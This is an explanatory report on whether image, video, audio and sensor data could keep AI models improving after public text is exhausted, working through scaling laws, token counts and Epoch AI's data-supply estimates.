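# Could training on video, audio and sensor data keep AI improving after text runs out?

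## What would it mean to keep scaling on data other than text?

Scaling in machine learning means training a larger model on more data with more computing power. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, owe much of their improvement to scaling, and most of their training data has been text. The supply of good public text is limited, so researchers have asked whether other kinds of data, or modalities, such as images, video, audio and sensor recordings, could support further scaling.

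In practice, this nearly always means adding other kinds of data to a model that also learns language. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020. Standalone vision models have lagged since then, and the largest models have become multimodal.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for developers using its Gemini models, puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next at each position in a very large body of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters,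 the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Loss measures a model's prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the data. A model that always spread its probability evenly over seven candidates, one of them correct, would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero on real text because no model can predict real text perfectly.

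### The scaling law, and why a shortage of data limits it

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, which should correspond to the inherent unpredictability of text. The term A/N^α is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on finite data. A and B set the scale of the two penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With β at 0.28, doubling the data removes only about 18% of the data penalty, and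 halving that penalty takes roughly twelve times the data.

Now suppose that the data runs out. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hold D at 1.4 trillion and let N grow:

| Parameters (N) | Size penalty (A/N^α) | Data penalty (B/D^β) | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
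| 700 billion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 0.017 | 0.163 | 1.87 |
| without limit | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

As the model grows with its data fixed, the size penalty approaches zero but the data penalty doesn't change. The loss therefore can't fall below E + B/D^β, which is about 1.85 here. Only more data lowers that floor, and ten times the tokens would bring it to about 1.78.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the general argument. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the constants fit them poorly. The original paper had rounded β too coarsely, and the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values (E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) put the floor for 1.4 trillion tokens at about 1.89. Only 0.075 of that is the data penalty, less than half of what the original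 constants imply, so there may be less to gain from additional text than the table suggests. An infinitely large model is also far outside the range that either group fitted, and the formula assumes a single pass over the data.

### How compute ties model size to data

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated that training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, so training it on D tokens takes a total of C ≈ 6ND. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, breaks down the six operations per parameter. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Chinchilla, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 ×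 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a fuller count for six models and found that the two were within 10% of each other.

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that increasing N and D in about equal proportion is compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for the compute used. A hundred times the compute then calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Chinchilla supported this conclusion by outperforming Gopher, a model four times its size that was trained with the same compute on far less text. By one of their estimates, a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, and requirements of that size turned attention to data other than text.

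### How images, video and sound become tokens

A common way to tokenize an image is to cut it into square patches. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A linear layer turns the colour values of each patch into a list of numbers as long as the one that represents a text token, so the model can handle patches and text in one sequence.

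Other designs convert images and sound into symbols from a fixed vocabulary, much like text. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of about 131,000 symbols for images and one of about 4,000 for audio. Each second of audio becomes 40 symbols.

Models usually take in video as a series of still frames, at a much lower rate than the camera recorded. Google samples one frame per second by default. According to Google's *Media resolution*, its Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 70 tokens for each video frame, 25 for each second of audio and 1,120 for a single image. A second of video with sound therefore takes about 95 tokens, and an hour takes about 340,000. At the high-detail setting, a frame takes 280 tokens and an hour of video with sound takes about 1.1 million. These rates apply to material that users send to a finished model,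 and training may use different rates.

So the number of tokens in a video depends heavily on an engineering choice, and tokens from different kinds of data don't necessarily carry the same amount of information. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 13,000 text tokens. As audio at Google's rate, it is 90,000 tokens, about seven times as many. The recording also holds tone of voice, accent and background noise, but a model won't necessarily learn seven times as much from it.

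### Predicting the next token, or removing noise

Once images or sounds have been converted into symbols from a fixed vocabulary, a model can learn them exactly as it learns text, by predicting the next symbol. Khandelwal and colleagues do this for all three of their modalities.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model with next-token prediction for text and a form of diffusion called flow matching for images and video frames. Training blends the numerical representation of an image with random noise in a random proportion, and the model learns to predict the difference between the clean image and the noise. The image loss is the squared error of that prediction, and the training objective is a weighted sum of the text and image losses. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and moves towards a clean picture in 25 steps.

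*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies diffusion to text instead of images and fits the same three-term formula. The optimal numbers of parameters and training tokens again grow at about equal rates, but for a given compute budget, the optimal amount of data is 2.2 to 6.7 times more than under the Chinchilla rule.

Some multimodal models, such as those of Shukor and colleagues, take in text and images but produce only text, using each image as context for predicting the words around it. A silent video with no description gives these models nothing to predict. They can learn about pictures only from paired data, such as images with captions, which excludes much of the world's video.

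### Why video tokens do not simply add to D

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to text, and D is the amount of text, so the formula gives no basis for counting a trillion video tokens as a trillion more tokens of D. Khandelwal and colleagues write a separate law for each modality, with its own constants. Their values for E are 1.91 for text, 5.67 for vision and 4.36 for audio. A higher E here does not mean a worse model, because losses in different modalities are not on a common scale. The vocabularies differ, and so does the unpredictability of what the tokens encode.

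They then add terms for cross-modal transfer, the effect of one modality on another. The law for text multiplies the number of text tokens by e^(vh), where h is the share of, say, image tokens in the training mixture and v is a fitted coefficient. If v is zero, the images do not change the floor on text loss. A positive v is equivalent to adding text, and a negative v to removing some. A further term covers the model capacity that other modalities take up.

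This formula implies a limit on how far video could replace text. Since h cannot exceed 1, even an unlimited supply of images could multiply the effective amount of text by at most e^v. Khandelwal and colleagues did not measure this ceiling directly. It follows from the shape of the formula, which they chose partly to keep the effective data from going negative. Still, it shows that the gain depends much more on transfer than on the raw number of tokens.

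### Adding vision to a text model, or training on everything from the start

Engineers have mostly built multimodal models by late fusion. They connect a finished text model to a vision encoder (a separate network already trained to turn images into useful representations) and continue training on images paired with text. A native multimodal model trains on several modalities from the start.

Researchers use "early" and "late" fusion in different ways. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use the words for when images enter training, and keep a ready-made vision encoder in both cases. Shukor and colleagues use them for where in the network the modalities meet, so one of their native models can also be a late-fusion model. They trained 457 models and found that late fusion had no inherent advantage when all the parts start from scratch.

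Native training is much better suited to testing whether other data can replace text. As Tong and colleagues point out, a ready-made text model brings its own knowledge, which makes it hard to tell what the images contributed. A late-fusion model that reasons well may have learned all of its reasoning from text. Native experiments also differ in how much they rely on earlier training. Tong and colleagues keep a vision encoder that others had trained, whereas Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, do without one.

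### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent multimodal models, including those of Wu and colleagues, are mixture-of-experts models. A "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with sets of smaller parallel networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In the models of Khandelwal and colleagues, the router picks 2 of 16 experts, and one further expert processes every token. Their largest model has 12.6 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, so training takes less than a third of the compute that the 6ND rule gives for a dense model of the same total size.

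Mixture-of-experts models add capacity to multimodal training with little extra compute, and their experts may specialise in different modalities. Shukor and colleagues found that experts tended to specialise in one modality, especially in the first and last layers, but Khandelwal and colleagues found no such separation in their models. The scaling laws in these papers also use different definitions of N, the parameter count. Wu and colleagues and Shukor and colleagues count only the parameters in use, while Khandelwal and colleagues count all of them, which changes the fitted constants.

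### What "gains" can mean

When people say that new kinds of data would keep AI improving, they may mean that models will get better at handling those kinds of data, for example at describing images or generating video. They may mean that models will get better at language and general reasoning, as they have so far with more text. Or they may mean that AI systems will do more useful work, whatever the source of the improvement. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

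Improvement in the added modality is the easiest to show, since its loss usually falls smoothly with scale, but lower loss does not always mean better ability. Liew and colleagues trained models on a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens of text and captioned images, varying only when they introduced the images. In their 1-billion-parameter models, introducing the images late instead of from the start lowered the loss on captions from 0.966 to 0.903. Scores on three vision benchmarks showed no consistent relation to caption loss across the two model sizes they tested. On text, loss rose from 3.026 to 3.159 and, as expected, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 48.6% to 45.7%.

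For language and reasoning, the relevant evidence comes from comparing, on text-only tests, a model trained on the extra modality with one trained without it. The result depends on what the experimenters hold equal. Wu and colleagues gave their models the same 250 billion text tokens and added varying amounts of image data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed broadly level, with some improvement in spatial reasoning. But training on the image tokens also uses compute. At the highest share of images, three image tokens for every ten of text, they estimate that matching the loss of a text-only model takes about 17% more compute in total. Adding images can therefore leave language performance unharmed without being a better use of compute than adding text.

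A model can become more useful without getting better at general reasoning. One that reads screens more accurately may complete more office tasks, and one that judges distances better may control a robot arm, even if their scores on a mathematics test stay the same. Scaling studies rarely measure these gains in useful work. None of the 16 text and 23 multimodal benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used involves completing a job from start to finish. Measuring these gains requires trials of whole tasks that record how often the system succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs.

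## Has scaling on text alone reached a plateau?

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that AI had reached "peak data". In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. In his view, another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform AI by itself.

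Sutskever's "peak data" claim was about the supply of text, and he did not say that models had stopped improving. Models can keep improving by other means when text runs short, and the gain from extra text can shrink while plenty of text remains. Claims about the supply of text, the gain from adding more, and whether models are still improving therefore need separate evidence.

### How much text is left

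*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study for Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the supply. It puts the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock excludes text too poor to train on and counts the rest more than once, because a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit. It also excludes text written by AI systems, as well as private messages, which are legally hard to use and belong to competing companies.

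Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections to estimate when developers would be using the entire stock of text. One extends the past growth of training sets. The other projects the growth of training compute and derives how much text a compute-optimal model would need. Their 80% confidence interval for the date runs from 2026 to 2032. On the compute-optimal path, the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which they expected in 2028. A rough check gives a similar figure. At about 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens).

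Developers often deliberately train smaller models on more text than is optimal, because smaller models cost less to run, which matters to a company with many users. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining and estimate that Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B tenfold. Developers would be using the whole stock of text by 2027 if they overtrained fivefold, or by 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold.

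Reported training sets are still well short of Epoch's central estimate of 300 trillion tokens. In 2025 Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, and Meta reported more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, including some from images and video. In February 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. Qwen3's total is 12% of Epoch's estimate, but the estimate assumes that models train on the same text more than once, which raised it by a factor of two to five. The stock of different tokens is more like 60 to 150 trillion, and Qwen3 used between a quarter and three-fifths of that. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their training sets, which may be larger.

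The forecast has also been wrong before. In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Stanford's AI Index carried a forecast for the same year, which The Information reported with some doubt. Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the error. They had assumed that good data had to be about half books, papers and other curated text, but other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better, which made their estimate of the stock of good text about five times larger. The rest of the revision came from the finding about repetition. Better filtering could raise the figure again. No newer estimate seems to have replaced the revised one. The recent work listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in November 2026 is about chips, data centres and spending.

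### What the remaining text would buy

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much training on the unused text would lower a model's loss. The table shows the law's data penalty, B/D^β, which is the part of the loss due to limited data, for three amounts of text. It uses both the original constants and the ones corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Training text | Data penalty, original constants | Data penalty, corrected constants |
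|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| 36 trillion tokens (Qwen3) | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| 300 trillion tokens (Epoch's estimate) | 0.036 | 0.011 |

Increasing the training text from Chinchilla's amount to Qwen3's lowers loss by between 0.05 and 0.10. Increasing it further to all 300 trillion tokens would lower loss by only another 0.01 to 0.03. Adding more text does help less and less, but this was already true in 2022, because the formula has diminishing returns built in.

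It is much harder to say whether the remaining 0.01 to 0.03 fall in loss would be useful. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a small fall in the average loss could come from the few that depend on knowledge or reasoning. Applying the formula here is also a large extrapolation, since 300 trillion tokens is 600 times the most used in any of the runs it was fitted to.

After developers have used all the available text, they can still make models larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculated how much this would help with the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens. They found that the gains would eventually level off at the equivalent of about two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. This is a text plateau in the strict sense, and by their estimates it lies well beyond any model trained so far.

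Some of the disappointment with scaling after GPT-4 may have had nothing to do with text. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the hardware used to run models has limited their size. A model with trillions of parameters runs efficiently only on a group of closely linked chips that share several terabytes of fast memory. He says Nvidia's systems were about a year behind in providing this, which left OpenAI unable to offer a flagship model as large as its rivals could. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were probably the largest flagships of their time. The companies don't publish parameter counts, so this is informed guesswork. If it is right, many of the models released between 2023 and 2025 were smaller than the available training compute would have justified, and their modest gains are weak evidence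 about the returns to scale.

### Whether pretraining still pays

Gemini 3 became the main counterexample to "peak data". When Google released it in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, then a co-lead of the project, credited improvements in both pretraining and the training that follows it. He rejected the idea that scaling was over and said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. His reply was pointed because he and Sutskever had co-written the 2014 paper that the NeurIPS talk looked back on. But pretraining can improve through better data or a better design as well as through more text and compute, and Vinyals did not say how much each contributed.

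The record since then is mixed. In *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*, a report for Tencent, 博阳 (2026) writes that in August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put Google's chance of regaining the lead at practically zero. SemiAnalysis also believed that OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems and was preparing a very large model. Less than two months later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index of ten tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash line, scored 30 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

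In October 2026 Google attributed Argon's above-trend result on the company's internal capability index to more compute and more organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research by AI, which would have been an obvious alternative explanation. Alphabet had confirmed in July that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm.

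Argon's gains may not all come from pretraining. "More compute" can include compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Artificial Analysis attributes the gains to fewer invented facts and better work as an agent, and developers work hard on both after pretraining. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the cheaper line, had already reached 41, so nearly half of the 23-point gain over the earlier Pro model did not require a model of Argon's class. Argon also writes about 62,000 tokens per task, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so part of its score reflects lengthy written reasoning. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the Gemini 4 releases. This is hard to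 reconcile with the October report, unless much changed in a few weeks or the two accounts differ on how large a contribution has to be to matter.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Most of the recent progress in reasoning has come from training models to work through problems at length in text. A model that answers without written steps can't use that method, so an improvement here probably reflects a stronger underlying network. This is better evidence than a company's account of its own product, because later training explains this ability less easily. However, the finding does not show how much of the improvement came from additional text, so it does not give a rate of return.

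### Whether models have stopped improving

AI capabilities have not reached a plateau. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to late 2025, finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the change dating to April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the organisation METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

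Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which weakens the case for text scaling. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Scores for models without reasoning are the closer measure of progress from pretraining, and they are still rising. The measure is imperfect because developers have put most of their effort into reasoning models, and models without reasoning may have learned from the output of reasoning models. On these figures, progress since 2024 would have been less than half as fast without the newer methods. A company that relied on pretraining alone could reasonably have thought it was reaching a plateau, even as AI in general sped up.

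### How far the premise holds in December 2026

None of this evidence isolates the effect of text. Llama 4's training data included images and video. Google has presented its Gemini models as multimodal from the start, and Argon accepts images as well as text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. No company has published a comparison between text-only and multimodal models at this scale, so when a multimodal model improves, outsiders can't tell how much the text contributed or whether a text-only model would have stalled. The lack of a visible plateau is therefore weak evidence that text alone is still enough, and equally weak evidence that images have made up for a shortage of text.

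The forecast for the next few years is easier to assess because compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that the cost of running models is unlikely to crowd out training, because better models are more worthwhile to run. According to a forum estimate from late 2025, models trained between 2029 and 2031 will use 100 to 400 times as much compute as the best models in use when it was made. A collapse in AI investment might lower that by up to a factor of three.

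People cite this estimate against the idea that scaling is over, but it also implies a shortage of text. Under the compute-optimal rule, 100 to 400 times the compute calls for 10 to 20 times the text. The largest published training sets have 30 to 40 trillion tokens, so this would require 300 to 800 trillion, which is at or above Epoch's central estimate of the available text. That starting point may be too high, because the published sets were mostly used for fairly small, overtrained models, and models could grow larger before they needed more text. The forum estimate comes with a similar forecast of some trouble with text at 2026 levels of compute and probably a lot by 2028 to 2030. Its author is tentative about this, because researchers have mostly assumed unlimited data and may find ways to learn more from less once they have to.

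As far as published figures show, usable text has not run out as of 2026. Pretraining still seems to improve models, although newer methods account for much of the recent progress. But by about 2030, companies plan to have so much compute that using it all for training would probably take more public text than exists. Villalobos and colleagues name learning from other modalities, synthetic text and more efficient use of data as three ways past that point, and they expect such efforts to succeed once companies spend seriously on them. For now, a developer who adds video to a training run usually still has unused text, so the video has to improve the model more than that text would.

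## How much image, video, audio and sensor data is there, counted in tokens?

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much image, video and audio data developers could train on, as part of a report on what might limit AI training by 2030. In its central estimates, images and video together amount to slightly fewer tokens than the text on the indexed web, and audio amounts to far fewer. Epoch calculated each estimate by multiplying the amount of material by the number of tokens that one image or one second is worth. The amounts are uncertain, but the token values are more uncertain, and the estimates depend heavily on them.

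### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

For video, Epoch AI started from a count of about 14 billion YouTube videos averaging 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in all. It rounded this up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet, arguing that the total is unlikely to be much greater because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic. For images, it started from an estimate that people take about a trillion photographs a year and assumed roughly ten years' worth, or 10 trillion. That total includes photographs nobody posts, so the public supply must be smaller.

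Epoch AI based its conversion to tokens on a compact image tokenizer that Yu and colleagues published in 2024. The tokenizer encodes an image of 256 by 256 pixels as 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each of these tokens carries at most 11 bits of information, while a token from a typical text vocabulary of 65,536 carries up to 16. Epoch AI therefore scaled the 32 tokens down by 11/16, to 22 text-equivalent tokens, and used the same value for a second of video.

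The main sources of audio are podcasts (about 350 billion seconds) and music (about 24 billion seconds on Spotify). Epoch AI estimated the total at 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds, leaving out most of the sound in videos because it largely duplicates what the video already contains. Good audio compression needs less than 1,500 bits a second, or just under 100 tokens a second at 16 bits per token.

| Data | Amount | Tokens per image or second | Total tokens |
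|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10 trillion | 22 | 220 trillion |
| Video | 10 trillion seconds | 22 | 220 trillion |
| Audio | 0.5–1 trillion seconds | about 100 | 50–100 trillion |
| Text on the indexed web | | | 500 trillion |

### From 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion

These are central guesses. Epoch AI then ran a simulation that varied the amount of data, its quality, tokenizer efficiency and how many times a model trains on the same material. The simulation gave a range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion (20,000 trillion) effective tokens by 2030, including text. The bottom of that range is lower than the central estimate for text alone.

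Epoch AI's worked example for the top of the range starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video. At 100 tokens each, the images and video come to 4 quadrillion tokens, for a total of 6 quadrillion. Growth to 2030 doubles this to 12 quadrillion, and filtering removes 80%, leaving 2.4 quadrillion. Training on this data ten times brings the total to 24 quadrillion, which Epoch AI rounds to about 20 quadrillion.

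So most of the high figure comes from repetition, with the tenth pass over the data counted as worth as much as the first. Villalobos and colleagues cap the benefit of repetition at a factor of five, which brings the same example to 12 quadrillion tokens.

### The claim of tenfold larger training runs

The central figures don't support Epoch AI's conclusion that images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone. Adding 440 trillion visual tokens to 500 trillion text tokens multiplies the supply by 1.9, and audio raises that to about 2. Under the compute-optimal rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so doubling the data supports runs about four times larger. A tenfold increase requires 3.2 times the data, or more than a quadrillion tokens from sources other than text.

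The report's summary says that multimodal data could plausibly triple the supply, and three squared is close to ten. The tripling seems to come from the suggestion, just before the tenfold claim, that images and video might each contribute as much as text. But at 22 tokens, each contributes 220 trillion, less than half as much as text.

The published central figures support a fourfold increase better than a tripling. The footnotes to this passage give the sources of the amounts and token values but don't explain the difference. One footnote gives a range of 2 to 290 tokens for an image or a second of video. A value of about 50, well within that range, would produce the tripling, but none of the footnotes uses it.

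### Other counts of the same material

Two months before that report, in June, an Epoch AI paper by Villalobos and colleagues had estimated much larger totals of 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. It assumed about 30 tokens per image or per second of video. The video estimate started from YouTube's figure of 500 hours uploaded every minute, which is almost a trillion seconds a year, and assumed ten years of uploads. To cover all other platforms, the paper then divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic, which multiplied the total by about fourteen. Epoch AI's August report used the same 7% share to argue that there was little video outside YouTube.

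The June total also contains a mistake. With the stated inputs, 30 tokens a second gives about 4,000 trillion tokens, but the published total of 1,350 trillion corresponds to 10 tokens a second.

A direct measurement of TikTok suggests that the August figure for video is too low. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how the platform numbers its posts and used this to collect nearly every accessible post from one minute of each hour on a day in April 2024. They estimated that users made 269 million posts that day, and the ones they could retrieve averaged about 20 seconds. If that day was typical, TikTok receives about 2 trillion seconds of video a year, twice the YouTube rate that Villalobos and colleagues used. But much of it soon becomes unavailable. Of the 12 million posts made in one hour, the researchers could retrieve only 5 million, mainly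 because users had deleted the others or made them private.

Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports a more recent count by the research firm Omdia, which found 29 billion videos on YouTube at the end of 2025, with 280,000 years of footage. That is 8.8 trillion seconds, close to Epoch AI's starting figure, because Omdia counted twice as many videos but their average length, about five minutes, was half as long. Short videos now make up over 90% of new uploads, which may partly explain the shorter average. The two counts used different methods, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

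The biggest change in the forecasts came in September 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, says that multimodal data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, based on existing ways of tokenizing it. The report shows no calculation, but the August 2024 amounts give the same result if each image and each second of video counts as 256 tokens. The visual total is then 5,120 trillion tokens, and the combined supply is about eleven times the text. On this reading, the estimate grew because the same footage was counted as more tokens.

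Epoch AI says the tenfold figure holds only if training on this data improves valuable abilities by a corresponding amount. It expects much more multimodal training in the near term but is unsure whether companies will go further. In its shorter summary of the report, Epoch AI responds to worries about a shortage by citing the remaining text and synthetic data, but not multimodal data.

### How much depends on tokens per second

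The table converts three amounts of video into tokens at three rates. The first amount is Epoch AI's total for the internet, and the other two are possible sizes for a collection of recorded work.

| Amount of video | 22 tokens per second | 100 tokens per second | 256 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion seconds | 220 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 2,560 trillion |
| 1 million hours | 0.08 trillion | 0.36 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
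| 10 million hours | 0.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 9.2 trillion |

Depending on the number of tokens per second, the same online video could amount to less than half as many tokens as the text on the indexed web or five times as many. All three rates have some basis in practice. Google's default settings for Gemini use about 95 tokens per second of video with sound, close to the rate in the middle column. Shukor and colleagues divide each image into 256 patches, which matches the rate in the last column at one frame per second.

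At the lowest rate, an image is stored as 32 tokens of 11 bits each, or 44 bytes, which is enough for about 44 characters of plain text. That may preserve the general scene but can't preserve a page of writing, so 22 tokens a second is a poor guide to the value of a recorded computer screen. At the high end, 256 tokens per image or second of video would make visual data 91% of the combined supply of text, images and video. Epoch AI found that multimodal models in 2024 trained on mixtures with 10% to 40% image data, so using the whole supply would mean training on a much larger share of visual data.

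Recorded work yields relatively few tokens at any of these rates. A million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, comes to less than a trillion tokens, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion. Ten million hours would equal 2% of Qwen3's total at the lowest rate, 22 tokens per second, and 26% at the highest, 256 tokens per second. Matching the total would take about 455 million hours at the lowest rate or 39 million at the highest.

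Collections of recorded work on this scale are too small to make up for a shortage of text. Their value would have to come from showing things that web text and ordinary online video rarely show, which a token count doesn't measure.

### Why raw counts mislead

A stationary camera records almost the same picture every second, but a tokenizer with a fixed rate produces the same number of tokens however little changes. File sizes give a rough idea of the repetition, because video compression mainly stores what changes between frames. Epoch AI puts a typical high-resolution photograph at 2 megabytes and a second of high-definition video at about 0.2 megabytes. By that measure, a second of video contains a tenth as much information as a photograph, although the central estimate counts them equally. Counting video at a tenth would cut the online total from 220 trillion tokens to 22 trillion. File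 size is an imperfect measure, since a model learns very little from footage of leaves moving in the wind, which takes up a lot of data.

Speech may be some of the most usable material in video, because developers can add transcripts directly to their text data without having to show that training on images improves a model's language ability. At three tokens a second, 10 trillion seconds of uninterrupted talk would give 30 trillion tokens of transcript, about as much as the largest published text training sets. The real figure must be much lower, because many videos contain music, silence or several people repeating the same news.

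Filtering would reduce the total further. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, discarded about 85% of its tokens. If developers removed 80% of online video, as in Epoch AI's worked example, the 220 trillion tokens would fall to 44 trillion, slightly more than Qwen3's text. The right share to remove from video could be quite different, because it depends on what the model should learn.

Popularity is a poor guide to what developers should keep. Cyprus Mail reports that the most-watched 1% of YouTube videos take 91% of viewing time, and that music videos account for a third of it. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) studied random samples of YouTube and TikTok in *TubeStats and TokStats* and found that many uploaders don't seem to want a broad audience. A home video of someone fixing a tap may have only twelve views but teach a model more about plumbing than a popular music video would.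 Steel and colleagues found that the largest group of TikTok videos showed a person talking to the camera, while others showed everyday subjects such as sport and transport. These counts don't measure how much footage shows skilled work from start to finish.

Raw counts are most misleading for sensor data. Villalobos and colleagues note that astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes a year, which would be about 10^18 tokens, roughly a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video. But most of it is noise or repetition. Up to 0.4% of the human genome varies between people, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's biological sequences amount to only tens of trillions of tokens once duplicates are removed. Its central estimate omits scientific and astronomical data, as well as recordings of activity on people's devices.

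Cameras could also record far more than they do. Manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a year of continuous recording on all of them would produce 2 × 10^17 seconds of video. That is about 20,000 times Epoch AI's figure for video on the internet. The practical limit is therefore how much footage is both worth training on and available to developers.

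### Who can use the video

No developer has free access to all of this material. Google owns YouTube, and an Omdia analyst quoted by Cyprus Mail calls its videos the backbone of Gemini's video training data. Other companies have to license footage, collect their own or scrape it. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests, which they attribute at least partly to companies scraping it for AI training. YouTube has also changed how it delivers video, so yt-dlp, an open-source download tool, no longer works reliably. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, describes a similar trend for text, with a sharp rise in sites that block AI companies' crawlers.

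Different companies control the platforms, so a total for the whole internet overstates what any one company can use. Google has by far the strongest position in public video. A developer without a platform may benefit more from 10 million hours of licensed recordings than from 10 trillion seconds (about 2.8 billion hours) that it can't legally download.

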